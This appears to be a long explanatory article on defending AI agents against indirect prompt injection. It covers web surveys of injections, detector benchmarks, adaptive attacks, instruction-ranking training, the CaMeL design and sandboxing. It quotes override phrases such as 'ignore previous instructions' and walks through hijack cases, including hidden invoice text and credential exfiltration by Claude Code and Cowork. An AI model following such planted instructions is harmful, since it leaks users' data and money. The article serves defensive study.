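Most of the hostile text found in one large search of the web came from a small set of templates. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions." Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers checked them, partly by hand, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

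That seems promising for signatures, but Khodayari and colleagues could find only injections containing phrases they had thought to search for. Most of the injections they found also had little in common with the invoice. The most common template told the AI to return random numbers, and many site owners were trying to keep AI companies from copying their content. Only 13 injections tried to extract secrets or other data.

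Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after searching the public web. Most simple matches were harmless, and the malicious ones were unsophisticated, but malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Searching for fixed phrases does find some real attacks. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes live examples, including attempted financial fraud, that the security company found with phrases like "If you are an LLM."

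The paragraph in the designer's invoice contains no such phrase, and its author could reword it endlessly. A malware author can also produce endless variants, but each must still run and do the same damage, which gives behavior monitoring something to recognize. A hostile paragraph only has to get a model to follow it, and many different paragraphs might do that.

Professional attackers may repeat themselves more. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Some strategies worked across several tasks and model families. Attacks that succeeded against the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. Anyone who finds such an attack has a reason to reuse it, and reuse would give defenders more examples to learn from.

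### Who reports an attack

Malware often leaves a file that an antivirus program can send to the antivirus company, but a hijacked agent may leave only an ordinary-looking email in the sent folder. In the competition, an attack counted as successful only if it also met a standard for concealment. Attackers succeeded against every model, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* by Gray Swan, the security company that released the results. The designer might not report the theft of her tax return for months, if she ever discovers it.

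An assistant's maker may be in a better position than she is. If the assistant runs on the maker's servers, every hostile message and the actions that follow pass through them. But the maker still has to work out which messages caused harm, and examining private email raises problems that collecting suspicious programs mostly did not.

Security researchers fill some of this gap. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, has found injections on live websites through its own monitoring, including one meant to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of serious flaws in Chrome's agent. Companies also look for attacks before anyone reports them. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by trial and error, that searches for ways to hijack the company's browser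 agent so that OpenAI can fix the flaws before others exploit them.

Makers can easily distribute a fix, especially to agents that run on their own servers, but their knowledge of current attacks limits how well it works.

### Blocking bad sites and allowing good ones

SmartScreen also blocks dangerous websites, and people often ask Lawrence whether it could protect agents too. In *AI Injection Attacks*, a 2025 post on text/plain, he answers that agents should avoid known bad sites, but that this is far from enough. New bad sites appear constantly, and SmartScreen looks for phishing, malware and technical-support scams, so it is very unlikely to have recognized a site that attempts prompt injection.

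The alternative is to let agents visit only sites known to be good, but Lawrence says nobody has a list of them. SmartScreen's closest equivalent is a list of high-traffic sites that are unlikely to host the threats it handles. Even a well-run site may carry comments, advertisements and snippets from elsewhere, any of which can contain hostile instructions.

The search by Khodayari and colleagues supports this last point, but it also shows that text from outsiders is only part of the problem. About 19% of the injections in their main sample were in material that outsiders had added to someone else's site, such as job postings and comments. The sites' own operators had written the rest.

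Email is an even clearer case, because the invoice reaches the designer's assistant through her mail provider, which any list of good sites would have to include. Her assistant could accept invoices only from senders she has dealt with before, but then it couldn't pay a new supplier, and it would still trust a hostile message sent from a regular supplier's hacked account.

### What happened when attackers adapted

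In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions tested 12 defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks. They argued that developers had mostly tested their defenses against fixed collections of old attacks. The researchers instead used adaptive attackers, who study a particular defense and keep changing their approach until something works.

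The attacks bypassed all 12 defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the developers of most had originally reported rates near zero. Four of the defenses were detectors, and automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

These conditions were demanding because the automated attacker had ample computing power and could see the detector's score after each attempt. An attacker emailing invoices to strangers would not normally see these scores, but could practice on a detector that is free to download. Nasr and colleagues judged that detectors can block some unsophisticated attacks and are a useful but limited part of a broader defense. Cohen had reached a similar conclusion about viruses four decades earlier.

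### Detectors in 2026

Newer detectors do better on some tests. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, evaluated 15 of them on the sort of text that an agent's tools return. Two of the tests, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate agents doing work such as handling email, banking and customer service. A third, BIPIA, inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts in a test, then measured how many attacks it caught. The last column shows how many AgentDojo tasks a false alarm would have stopped at the detector's standard threshold.

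| Detector | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA | Harmless tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82% | 100% | 38% | 0% |
| Wolf Defender | 74% | 91% | 4% | 3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69% | 58% | 10% | 2% |
| Prismor | 72% | 15% | 4% | 18% |
| PIGuard | 2% | 53% | 95% | 60% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 1% | 10% | 1% | 69% |

PIGuard's results show that a single test can be misleading. It was the best detector on BIPIA, but its developers had trained it on more than 1,000 examples from BIPIA. It was one of the worst on AgentDojo, where it gave its highest possible score to the harmless message "Password updated."

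Liu also found evidence that training a classifier on an attack's wording may not help it detect that attack. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52% of the texts containing attacks from its training data and 56% of those containing other attacks. Unlike an antivirus program, which recognizes a sample wherever it appears if it has the sample's signature, a text classifier can miss an attack it was trained on.

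Horizon-Labs performed best on both agent tests, even though Liu found none of the tests' attacks in the training data he checked. Its developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool results. This suggests that a detector can learn to recognize attacks it has never seen if they arrive in a familiar setting. However, the study used only fixed, published attacks, and Liu expects adaptive attackers to lower every detection rate. He also didn't test the commercial detectors available only as online services, so the results don't show how well the makers of the leading agents protect their products.

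False alarms are a particular problem with text about security. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested existing detectors alongside ones they had trained. One detector scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, using data similar to its training data. Yet it flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related texts from public sources. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on test examples built for the purpose, but false alarms remained common on the texts from public sources. Shire and Kim chose these texts to be difficult, so a third is not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary use. Still, the designer's assistant should be able to read similar harmless emails, such as a bank's warning about fraudulent messages.

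### When most alarms are false

Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 pages a day and one page in 10,000 is hostile. Its detector catches 99% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Over ten days the agent reads 10,000 pages:

- One page is hostile, and the detector almost certainly flags it.
- The other 9,999 are harmless, and the detector flags about 100 of them.

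So only about one alarm in a hundred is real. In general, if *r* is the share of pages that are hostile, *c* the share of hostile pages the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless pages it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = *rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

With the numbers above, the share of alarms that are real is 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.009999), or 0.98%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one harmless page in 10,000. Hostile pages may also be rarer than the one in 10,000 used here. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on roughly one page in 124,000, though their method missed unfamiliar wording and did not cover email. At that rate, only about one alarm in 1,250 would be real.

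The detector in this example is still valuable because it reduces the hostile pages the agent reads from one every ten days to about one every 1,000 days. But the harness also has to handle ten false alarms a day. If it asks the user about each one and she spends a minute on it, she loses about 60 hours a year. If it discards the pages without asking, she might miss a bill.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is a fair assumption for current detectors. Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of the harmless τ-bench results. It flagged none of the 339 from AgentDojo, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.9% of harmless texts would have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none in a sample that size. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of 1,533 harmless τ-bench results, which suggests a rate below 0.2%, but it caught fewer attacks.

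Antivirus programs have the same base-rate problem, because most files are harmless too. They can reduce it by checking a file's reputation, since millions of people run the same copy of a popular program and its hash identifies it as safe. But most of the designer's messages, including the genuine ones, would be "unknown" to a reputation service because they were sent only to her.

### When attackers can keep trying

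Anthropic wrote of a 1% attack success rate against its browser agent that it "still represents meaningful risk." Repetition is one reason. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and *n* attempts are independent, then

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 200, this is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The attacker could send 200 different messages to the designer or one message each to 200 people. In the second case, the attacker would expect to hijack two assistants.

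Real attempts against the same target are not independent. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) reports figures that Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 4.6 without additional safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that level after about eight. Attacks evidently keep failing in some situations and succeed quickly in others. If the 1% in the example is an average over easy and hard targets, 87% is therefore too high for repeated attempts on a typical target. However, an attacker who learns from each failure can improve the odds. In a more restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts on the same model failed.

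Models have since become better at resisting injection, partly because developers train them to do so. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 5. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker who made 200 would succeed at least once about 24% of the time.

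At that rate, one message to each of a million users would hijack roughly 1,300 assistants. But the maker can compare the many copies in a mass mailing and, if they are similar enough, block most of them after identifying the first few. To make the copies harder to match, the attacker can have a language model reword each one at little cost. If the attacker instead writes a single invoice for one designer, the maker has no other copies to compare it with.

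## Separating instructions from data

A detector has to recognize each hostile instruction among everything an agent reads. A more thorough approach would stop outsiders' text from acting as instructions, whatever its wording. Processors and databases gained this kind of protection against attacks that resemble prompt injection. Nobody has built an equivalent into a language model, but developers can build something similar around one.

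### How data becomes code

A computer's memory holds both a program's instructions and the data it works on, and it stores both as numbers. Attackers exploit this through buffer overflows:

1. A program reserves a fixed amount of memory, a buffer, for something it expects to receive, such as 64 bytes for a name. It doesn't check the length of what arrives.
2. The attacker sends 300 bytes, beginning with machine instructions. The excess runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever lies next to it.
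3. The excess replaces the return address, which determines where the processor continues once the program has dealt with the name. The new address is that of the buffer itself.
4. The processor continues from there and runs the attacker's instructions with the program's authority.

Slammer, Blaster and Sasser all spread through buffer overflows. In 2003 and 2004, makers of PC processors added a mark that an operating system can set on each block of memory. The system can then make a block writable or executable, but not both. With this rule in place, the attack fails at the fourth step because the processor won't run anything in the writable buffer. The program crashes instead of infecting the computer.

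Windows XP Service Pack 2 brought this protection to Windows in 2004. By default it covered only Windows' own components and programs whose developers had opted in, because some older programs ran code from memory meant for data. Some programs also have good reason to turn data into code. A browser, for example, translates a web page's scripts into machine instructions while the page loads. The rule still allows this, but the browser must have the operating system change the mark.

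Attackers got around the rule by reusing the program's own code. They overwrite the return address with the location of a useful fragment of the program, then chain many such fragments together, so everything the processor runs is in memory marked as executable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, acknowledges this gap but still calls the rule foundational. Operating systems later added defenses against code reuse, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses.

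### Prepared statements

Databases had a similar problem with SQL, the language in which most programs write their database queries. Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer's orders by inserting whatever the visitor types into a query:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Ada'`

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name changes the query to:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

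In this attack, called SQL injection, the visitor's first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the query. Since 1 always equals 1, the query returns everyone's orders.

Prepared statements prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the name separately. The website first sends the query with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the query's structure. When the website then sends the name, the structure is already fixed, so the database searches for a customer named `x' OR '1'='1`.

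*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes how slowly SQL injection declined. Security researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. After a decade of breaches, better defaults made such flaws rare.

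An operating system can apply the memory rule to many programs at once, but a prepared statement protects a website only if its developer uses one. SQL injection became rare as development tools made prepared statements the normal method.

### One stream of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each step, the harness joins the developer's standing instructions, the designer's request and the text of the invoice into one long sequence. It puts special markers between them to show who wrote each part. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next:

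P(next token | all tokens so far)

The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until the model finishes its answer or its request for an action.

These markers resemble the marks on memory, but nothing enforces them. Before a processor runs an instruction, its circuits check the mark on the block of memory that holds it, and nothing written in the block can change the result. In a language model, a marker is part of the input and affects the probabilities along with every word of the invoice. No separate component checks whether the request for a tax return came from the designer or from the white text.

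In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) ask readers to imagine a mark that protects memory only most of the time. If a check correctly denies access in 99% of cases, attackers can exploit the other 1%.

### Instructions that users want followed

Even a perfect mark would leave a harder problem unsolved, because an agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds. For example, a programming agent that connects to an unfamiliar service reads the service's manual and follows it. Skills and other extensions also consist largely of instructions that someone else wrote.

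Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize an issue (a report of a problem in a software project). The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and decides to summarize both. Text written by an outsider has changed what the agent does, and the user gets a better answer as a result.

The designer's invoice is similar. Even without the hidden paragraph, it is a stranger's request to send a specific amount of money to a specific place, and she has asked her assistant to carry out such requests. If the assistant ignored every instruction in her email, it couldn't pay her bills.

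According to Christodorescu and colleagues, whether a new instruction is a hijacking or a useful change of plan depends on where it came from and how much it changes the task. A line asking the designer to quote a reference number with her payment changes very little, but a request for her tax return brings in a document and a recipient unrelated to paying the bill.

Browsers deal with a similar problem when a web page loads scripts from other sites. The browser can usually identify the address each script came from, the page's owner has chosen which scripts to include, and a sandbox can limit what they do. An agent often can't tell who wrote a piece of text, and nobody has chosen in advance which texts it should obey. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that conventional systems can have a policy for deciding whether to run newly found code, but agents have no equivalent for newly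 found instructions.

### The argument that agents cannot have this protection

The software engineer Steve Newman makes a pessimistic comparison with the PC in Second Thoughts' *We’re In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, a 2025 post on his blog. His argument and David C's fit together as follows:

1. Secure designs for operating systems already existed in 1995. Windows 95 let any program do anything to any data because older programs relied on that freedom. Microsoft had a better design in Windows NT and needed to move everyone to it, which took until Windows XP.
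2. Separation works in processors and databases because they handle instructions and data differently, and engineers can enforce the difference.
3. A language model handles both in the same way, by predicting the next token.
4. Training, markers and detectors can therefore make a model less likely to follow an outsider's instructions, but they can't rule it out.
5. Attackers choose their own text and can keep trying, so a low probability of success is not good enough.
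6. Therefore nobody knows how to make an agent secure by design, even in principle.

The first premise overstates the security of operating systems in 1995. Ordinary PCs didn't get the memory rule until almost a decade later. Windows NT could stop one user from reading another's files, but a trojan could still read everything that the user who ran it could read. Engineers worked out much of the endpoint's protection after people were already using the products, so the lack of a complete design for agents in 2025 is weak evidence that nobody will find one.

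The third premise is correct, but predicting the next token only describes what a model produces, and a model could in principle learn to ignore outsiders' instructions. However, nobody can examine a trained model and show that it will do this for every possible text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves open whether anyone can build a practical model that provably keeps instructions and data apart, but it conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a separation that depends on the model.

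David C makes the point more cautiously than Newman, writing that SQL injection can be fully prevented but prompt injection may never be. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit the damage it can do when confused. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

The argument also has a gap between its last two steps. The earlier premises are about the model, but the conclusion is about the whole agent, which includes a harness made of ordinary software. Newman partly concedes this in a footnote that praises recent work on secure agents. But he objects that every technique so far either seriously restricts what agents can do or makes attacks harder without making them impossible.

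### Training models to rank instructions

One response is to make attacks succeed so rarely that the fifth premise matters less. Developers do this partly by training models to rank instructions by their source. The model maker's rules usually come first, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. Text that a tool returns has no authority of its own. Training includes cases where these sources conflict. For example, a user might ask for her latest email, which contains an order to forward the whole inbox. Training rewards the model for reading out the email without forwarding anything.

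OpenAI reports that such training raised the score of a small model, GPT-5 Mini, from 0.83 to 0.95 out of 1 on an internal test of conflicts between developers and users. Its score for conflicts between system-level rules and developers' instructions stayed at 0.86. A model can also do well on such tests by refusing too much, but its score on the training set's own check for needless refusals improved from 0.79 to 1.00. However, a general measure of preference for the model's answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

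OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used the attacks it produced to train its larger models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol from August 2026. The model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which come from the user, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks like the invoice.

The next model did much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives a figure for indirect attacks that corresponds to a success rate of 0.21%. Astra is the model behind Dots, so this result is directly relevant to consumer agents. Outside testing showed a smaller improvement. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions, covering programming, tool use and computer use. Attackers given 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against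 GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated indirect attacks, average success rate | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The success rate fell about eighteenfold on OpenAI's own test but only about threefold on Gray Swan's. Part of the difference is because Gray Swan's test counts 15 attempts instead of one. If the attempts were independent, its figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, still only a three- to fourfold improvement. A likely reason for the remaining gap is that OpenAI uses the GPT-Red approach both to train and to test the model, so Astra was trained against attacks more like those in OpenAI's test.

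Gray Swan also tested Claude Opus 5 and found a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. This is lower than Astra's rate, but the two tests may have used different attacks. Progress over the year has been fast. In February, VentureBeat reported that attackers with 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 57.1% of the time when it operated a graphical interface, even with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

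A particular user's chance of being hijacked also depends on how often attackers try and what other defenses they face, so none of these percentages measures it. A very low rate on one test also doesn't mean that a model is safe from other attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes a benchmark of long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, on which attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor says this is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company works in AI security and has an interest in finding such failures, but one working attack is enough to show that a model isn't immune.

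A rate of one in 480 would make the memory rule useless, because a worm can try the same computer thousands of times an hour. The same rate is more useful against hostile email, because every attempt leaves a message that the assistant's maker can examine. Even so, a prepared statement offers a very different kind of protection, because it works however many times an attacker tries.

Ranking sources also helps only when instructions conflict. The designer told her assistant to pay the week's bills, and the hidden paragraph gives the amount due as $940. Nothing she said contradicts this. A model could rank every source correctly and still pay $940 because it accepted the false amount.

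### Fixing the plan before reading the invoice

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and enforces the separation in the harness. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. David C calls their paper one of the first major publications on reducing prompt injection through design.

CaMeL works much like a prepared statement, in that it fixes the structure of the task before any outside text arrives. It divides the work between two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a written plan one step at a time. On the designer's request it would work roughly like this:

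1. The first model receives her request to pay the week's bills and a list of available tools. It doesn't see any of her email.
2. It writes a plan as a short computer program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which examines the design for use in companies, explains that these plans use a restricted version of the programming language Python. A simplified plan might read:

```
for message in find_invoices(since="Monday"):
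    bill = extract(message, ["payee", "amount", "pay_to"])
    pay(bill.payee, bill.amount, bill.pay_to)
```

3. The interpreter runs the plan and finds the printing company's email.
4. For the `extract` step, it passes the email to a second model. This model reads the invoice, including the white text, but has no tools. It can only fill in the three fields.
5. The interpreter labels each value with its source. The amount, for instance, carries a label showing that it came from an outside sender's email.
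6. Before making the payment, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow payments to suppliers the designer has already approved and require her consent for any others.

The attempt to steal the tax return fails because the plan contains no step that searches her folder or sends an email. The second model cannot add one, no matter how persuasive the hidden paragraph is or how often the attacker tries. This protection relies on the interpreter working correctly and on the first model seeing nothing that an attacker wrote, but it doesn't require either model to recognize an attack.

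The $940 charge is harder to stop. The second model has read the hidden paragraph and may return 940 as the amount and the attacker's link as the place to pay. Both values fit the plan, so only the policy can stop the payment, and somebody has to write that policy. If the policy requires approval whenever an amount comes from an outside email, the designer will have to approve nearly every bill.

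CaMeL has trouble with tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. If the designer asks her assistant to do whatever her accountant's latest email requests, the first model can't write a useful plan because it has no access to the email. The same problem arises when an agent has to learn how to use a new service from its manual, or finds halfway through a task that one issue depends on another. A plan can include branches, such as paying at once if a bill is overdue, but an attacker who controls the bill can influence which branch the interpreter takes.

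The design also needs tools with clear meanings. A policy can restrict who receives a payment if the tool is called `pay`. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that many browser agents work through clicks and keystrokes instead, and a rule about clicks does little to control where money goes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some features the restricted Python inherits from the full language make plans hard to check before they run, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

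CaMeL therefore answers part of Newman's argument, since it provides a secure design for agents whose tasks, such as paying a known supplier, can be planned before reading anything hostile. It also confirms his footnote, because the security comes from restricting what the agent can do. This makes the comparison with Windows 95 closer than he suggests. Microsoft also had a safer design that would have broken the programs people wanted to run. Developers could eventually rewrite most of those programs to do the same jobs within the new limits. It is much less certain that anyone can do this for an agent that people want mainly because it decides what to do next from what it has just read.

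### False data

Even if an agent never followed an outsider's instruction unless its user wanted it to, the designer could still lose her money. An attacker could send an invoice with the printing company's name, the usual $240 charge and the attacker's own account number, but no hidden instructions. The assistant would treat the account number as data and still pay the wrong person.

Prepared statements have the same limit. They stop a customer's address from rewriting a query, but they don't stop the database from storing a false one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns of the same problem in agents, where hostile data can corrupt the details of an action even when the agent ignores every instruction in that data.

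Criminals were sending businesses invoices with altered account numbers long before AI agents existed. A careful bookkeeper compares the number with the one on the supplier's last invoice and calls the supplier if it has changed. A harness can make the same comparison and hold the payment if the numbers differ, regardless of any explanation in the new invoice. The check can't help with a supplier's first invoice, because there is no earlier number to compare it with.

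## Sandboxes and limited privileges

A detector can miss the hidden paragraph in the designer's invoice, and a model trained to ignore such text may still follow it. A sandbox limits the damage when that happens by restricting which files, network addresses and functions a program can reach. Phones and browsers use sandboxes so people can run software from strangers without giving it access to everything they have. Developers now put agents in sandboxes too, but an agent often needs access to the same things an attacker wants.

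### Each app has its own rights

On a traditional desktop system, a game the designer runs can read her tax return because it has the same access to her files as she does. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with Android, where an action should happen only if the user, the app's developer and the platform all consent.

Android enforces much of this with an old mechanism. Unix systems gave each person who shared a computer a user ID, and stopped people from opening each other's private files. Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains how Android applies the same idea to apps:

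1. When someone installs a game, Android assigns it a user ID of its own.
2. The game runs in its own process, a running program with separate memory, and its private files belong to its ID.
3. If the game tries to open the banking app's files, the kernel checks the ID and denies access.

The check applies even if the same person installed both apps. Unlike a malware detector, Android doesn't have to recognize the game as malicious. Malware generally has to exploit a flaw in the kernel to get around the check.

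Android's original sandbox had gaps, which Google narrowed over about a decade. Developers could once make an app's files readable by every other app, which led to leaks and confused deputy flaws. Android 9 blocked this for apps targeting that version or later. Android 8 had already limited which kernel functions apps could call, and Android 10 restricted their direct access to shared files.

iPhones follow a similar rule. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, each outside developer's app gets its own home directory, and can reach other information only through services that the system provides. Access to user data and certain features depends on entitlements, permissions that the developer signs into the app so that nobody can change them later.

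### Each website has its own process

Web pages contain programs from strangers, and a browser runs them as soon as a page opens. The same-origin policy normally lets a page read only content from its own origin, which is roughly the website it came from. If a user has her bank open in one tab and a hostile site in another, the hostile page can't read her balance. The policy also covers frames, which display one page inside another and are used for many advertisements.

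A flaw in the browser can defeat this policy, especially if pages from different sites share a process. Early browsers ran everything in a single process. Chrome moved pages into separate, sandboxed processes that couldn't directly reach the user's files. It later added Site Isolation, which gives each website its own process even when one site appears in a frame on another. An attacker who takes over the process showing a hostile page still has to get past another boundary to reach the bank's data.

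This redesign required changes elsewhere in the browser. Engineers even had to rebuild the tool for finding a word on a page so that it worked across processes without leaking information between them (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*).

### Access and information flow

A sandbox controls what a program can reach, but not where the program sends data it has already read. A map app, for example, may need both the phone's location and the internet. If the sandbox allows both, it can't stop the app from sending the location to an advertiser.

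Information-flow control addresses this problem. It attaches a label to the location data, carries the label over to anything computed from that data, and checks it before anything leaves the phone. A policy might let the location out only after the app has removed identifying details. When a result draws on several inputs, the usual rule is that it carries all their labels:

labels of the result = labels of input 1 ∪ labels of input 2 ∪ …

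If the designer's tax return is labeled "tax" and the invoice is labeled "outside sender," a summary of both carries both labels. A policy could then stop anything labeled "tax" from being sent to anyone except her accountant.

### Separate accounts for agents on Windows

In October 2025, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* announced that agents could run under their own accounts. This resembles Android's use of separate user IDs for apps. Users share files with an agent's account much as they would with a family member who uses the same PC.

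The agent works in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop. It can click and type there while the user keeps working, and it has limited access to what the user is doing. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that the preview was off by default and that only an administrator could turn it on. The document also states the principle that agents should access sensitive information, such as card data, only in specific contexts the user has authorized.

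The preview's file permissions were much broader than this principle suggests. An agent could get read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. By December 2025, users could choose for each agent whether to allow access always, never or only after a prompt, but one choice covered all six folders. If the designer gave an agent access to Downloads to find an invoice, the agent could also open Documents, where many people keep their tax returns.

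The Execution Containers that Microsoft introduced in June 2026 allow finer control. A developer writes a policy for an agent, and Windows enforces it while the agent runs. The early preview includes two forms of isolation. Process isolation restricts model-written code to the files and network domains listed in the policy. GitHub's programming agent, Copilot CLI, already uses it. Session isolation, which suits long-running agents, gives an agent a separate account and keeps it away from the user's desktop, clipboard and keyboard input.

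Microsoft also plans to offer micro-VMs, which are small virtual machines that start quickly. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Malicious code that exploits a flaw in that kernel still has to break through a boundary that the processor helps enforce. Microsoft says it is adding this layer because research shows that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

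### Sandboxes for programming agents

A programming agent is easier to confine than an office assistant because much of its work stays in one folder. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. *How we contain Claude across products* describes the sandbox that Anthropic added later. Inside it, the agent can read files but can write only within the project folder, and it has no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84% because the sandbox limits what most commands can do. That figure measures convenience and doesn't indicate how many attacks the sandbox stops.

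Anthropic chose stronger isolation for Claude Cowork, which does general office work, because its typical users can't judge whether a command is dangerous. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can access a folder the user has selected but not her other files or her passwords. She can make the folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included a step that sent login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the prompt came from the employee, a detector would have had little to flag, and ranking instructions by their source would have favored the attack. A sandbox could have stopped it by keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach or by blocking the transfer.

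In another case, data could leave a sandbox that was working correctly. Cowork's network rules allowed connections to Anthropic's servers, which Cowork needs to function. An outside party reported that hidden instructions in a file could lead Cowork to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The transfer went through because its destination was on the approved list. Anthropic now also checks that such requests belong to the user's own session. The company concluded that approving an address gives an agent, and anyone who hijacks it, access to every function available there.

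Isolation can also interfere with other defenses. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterward, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

### Limits on which websites an agent can use

A browser agent has to cross the boundaries that Site Isolation enforces. To shop for a recipe's ingredients, for example, it reads one website and fills a cart on another. Google launched such an agent, called auto browse, on January 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

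Parker describes Chrome's Agent Origin Sets, which are meant to limit the sites an agent can read and act on. For each task, the browser keeps one list of read-only origins, whose content the agent can read, and another of read-writable origins, where it can also click and type. If the task were to buy ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site would be on the first list and the grocery store on the second. Chrome withholds frames from unlisted origins, so the model wouldn't see an unrelated advertisement or any instructions hidden in it. An attacker could also have the agent put stolen data in a web address, so Chrome restricts model-generated addresses to known public ones.

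Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable origins. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still describes limiting agents to relevant origins but does not mention whether Google has added the read-only list.

A component that sees no web content decides which origins are relevant. When the agent tries to open a new site, a variant of the User Alignment Critic makes this decision. The critic is a separate model that vetoes actions unrelated to the user's goal. When it rejects an action, the main model revises its plan and can return control to the user after repeated failures.

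In Android's sandbox, the kernel compares fixed IDs and permissions, but Chrome's critic has to judge what a request means. Keeping web content away from the critic doesn't make its judgment reliable. Roesner and Kohlbrenner question how Chrome determines relevance and how well that process resists hostile input.

### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven browsers with AI agents in January and February 2026. They built harmless test websites and asked each agent to summarize pages, read frames and tabs, and type into forms. They tested OpenAI's Atlas browser with and without Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages.

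| Browser agent | Read frames from other sites | Read tabs from other sites | Typed into a page at the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, using auto browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard mode | No | Through chat memory | After permission to switch modes |
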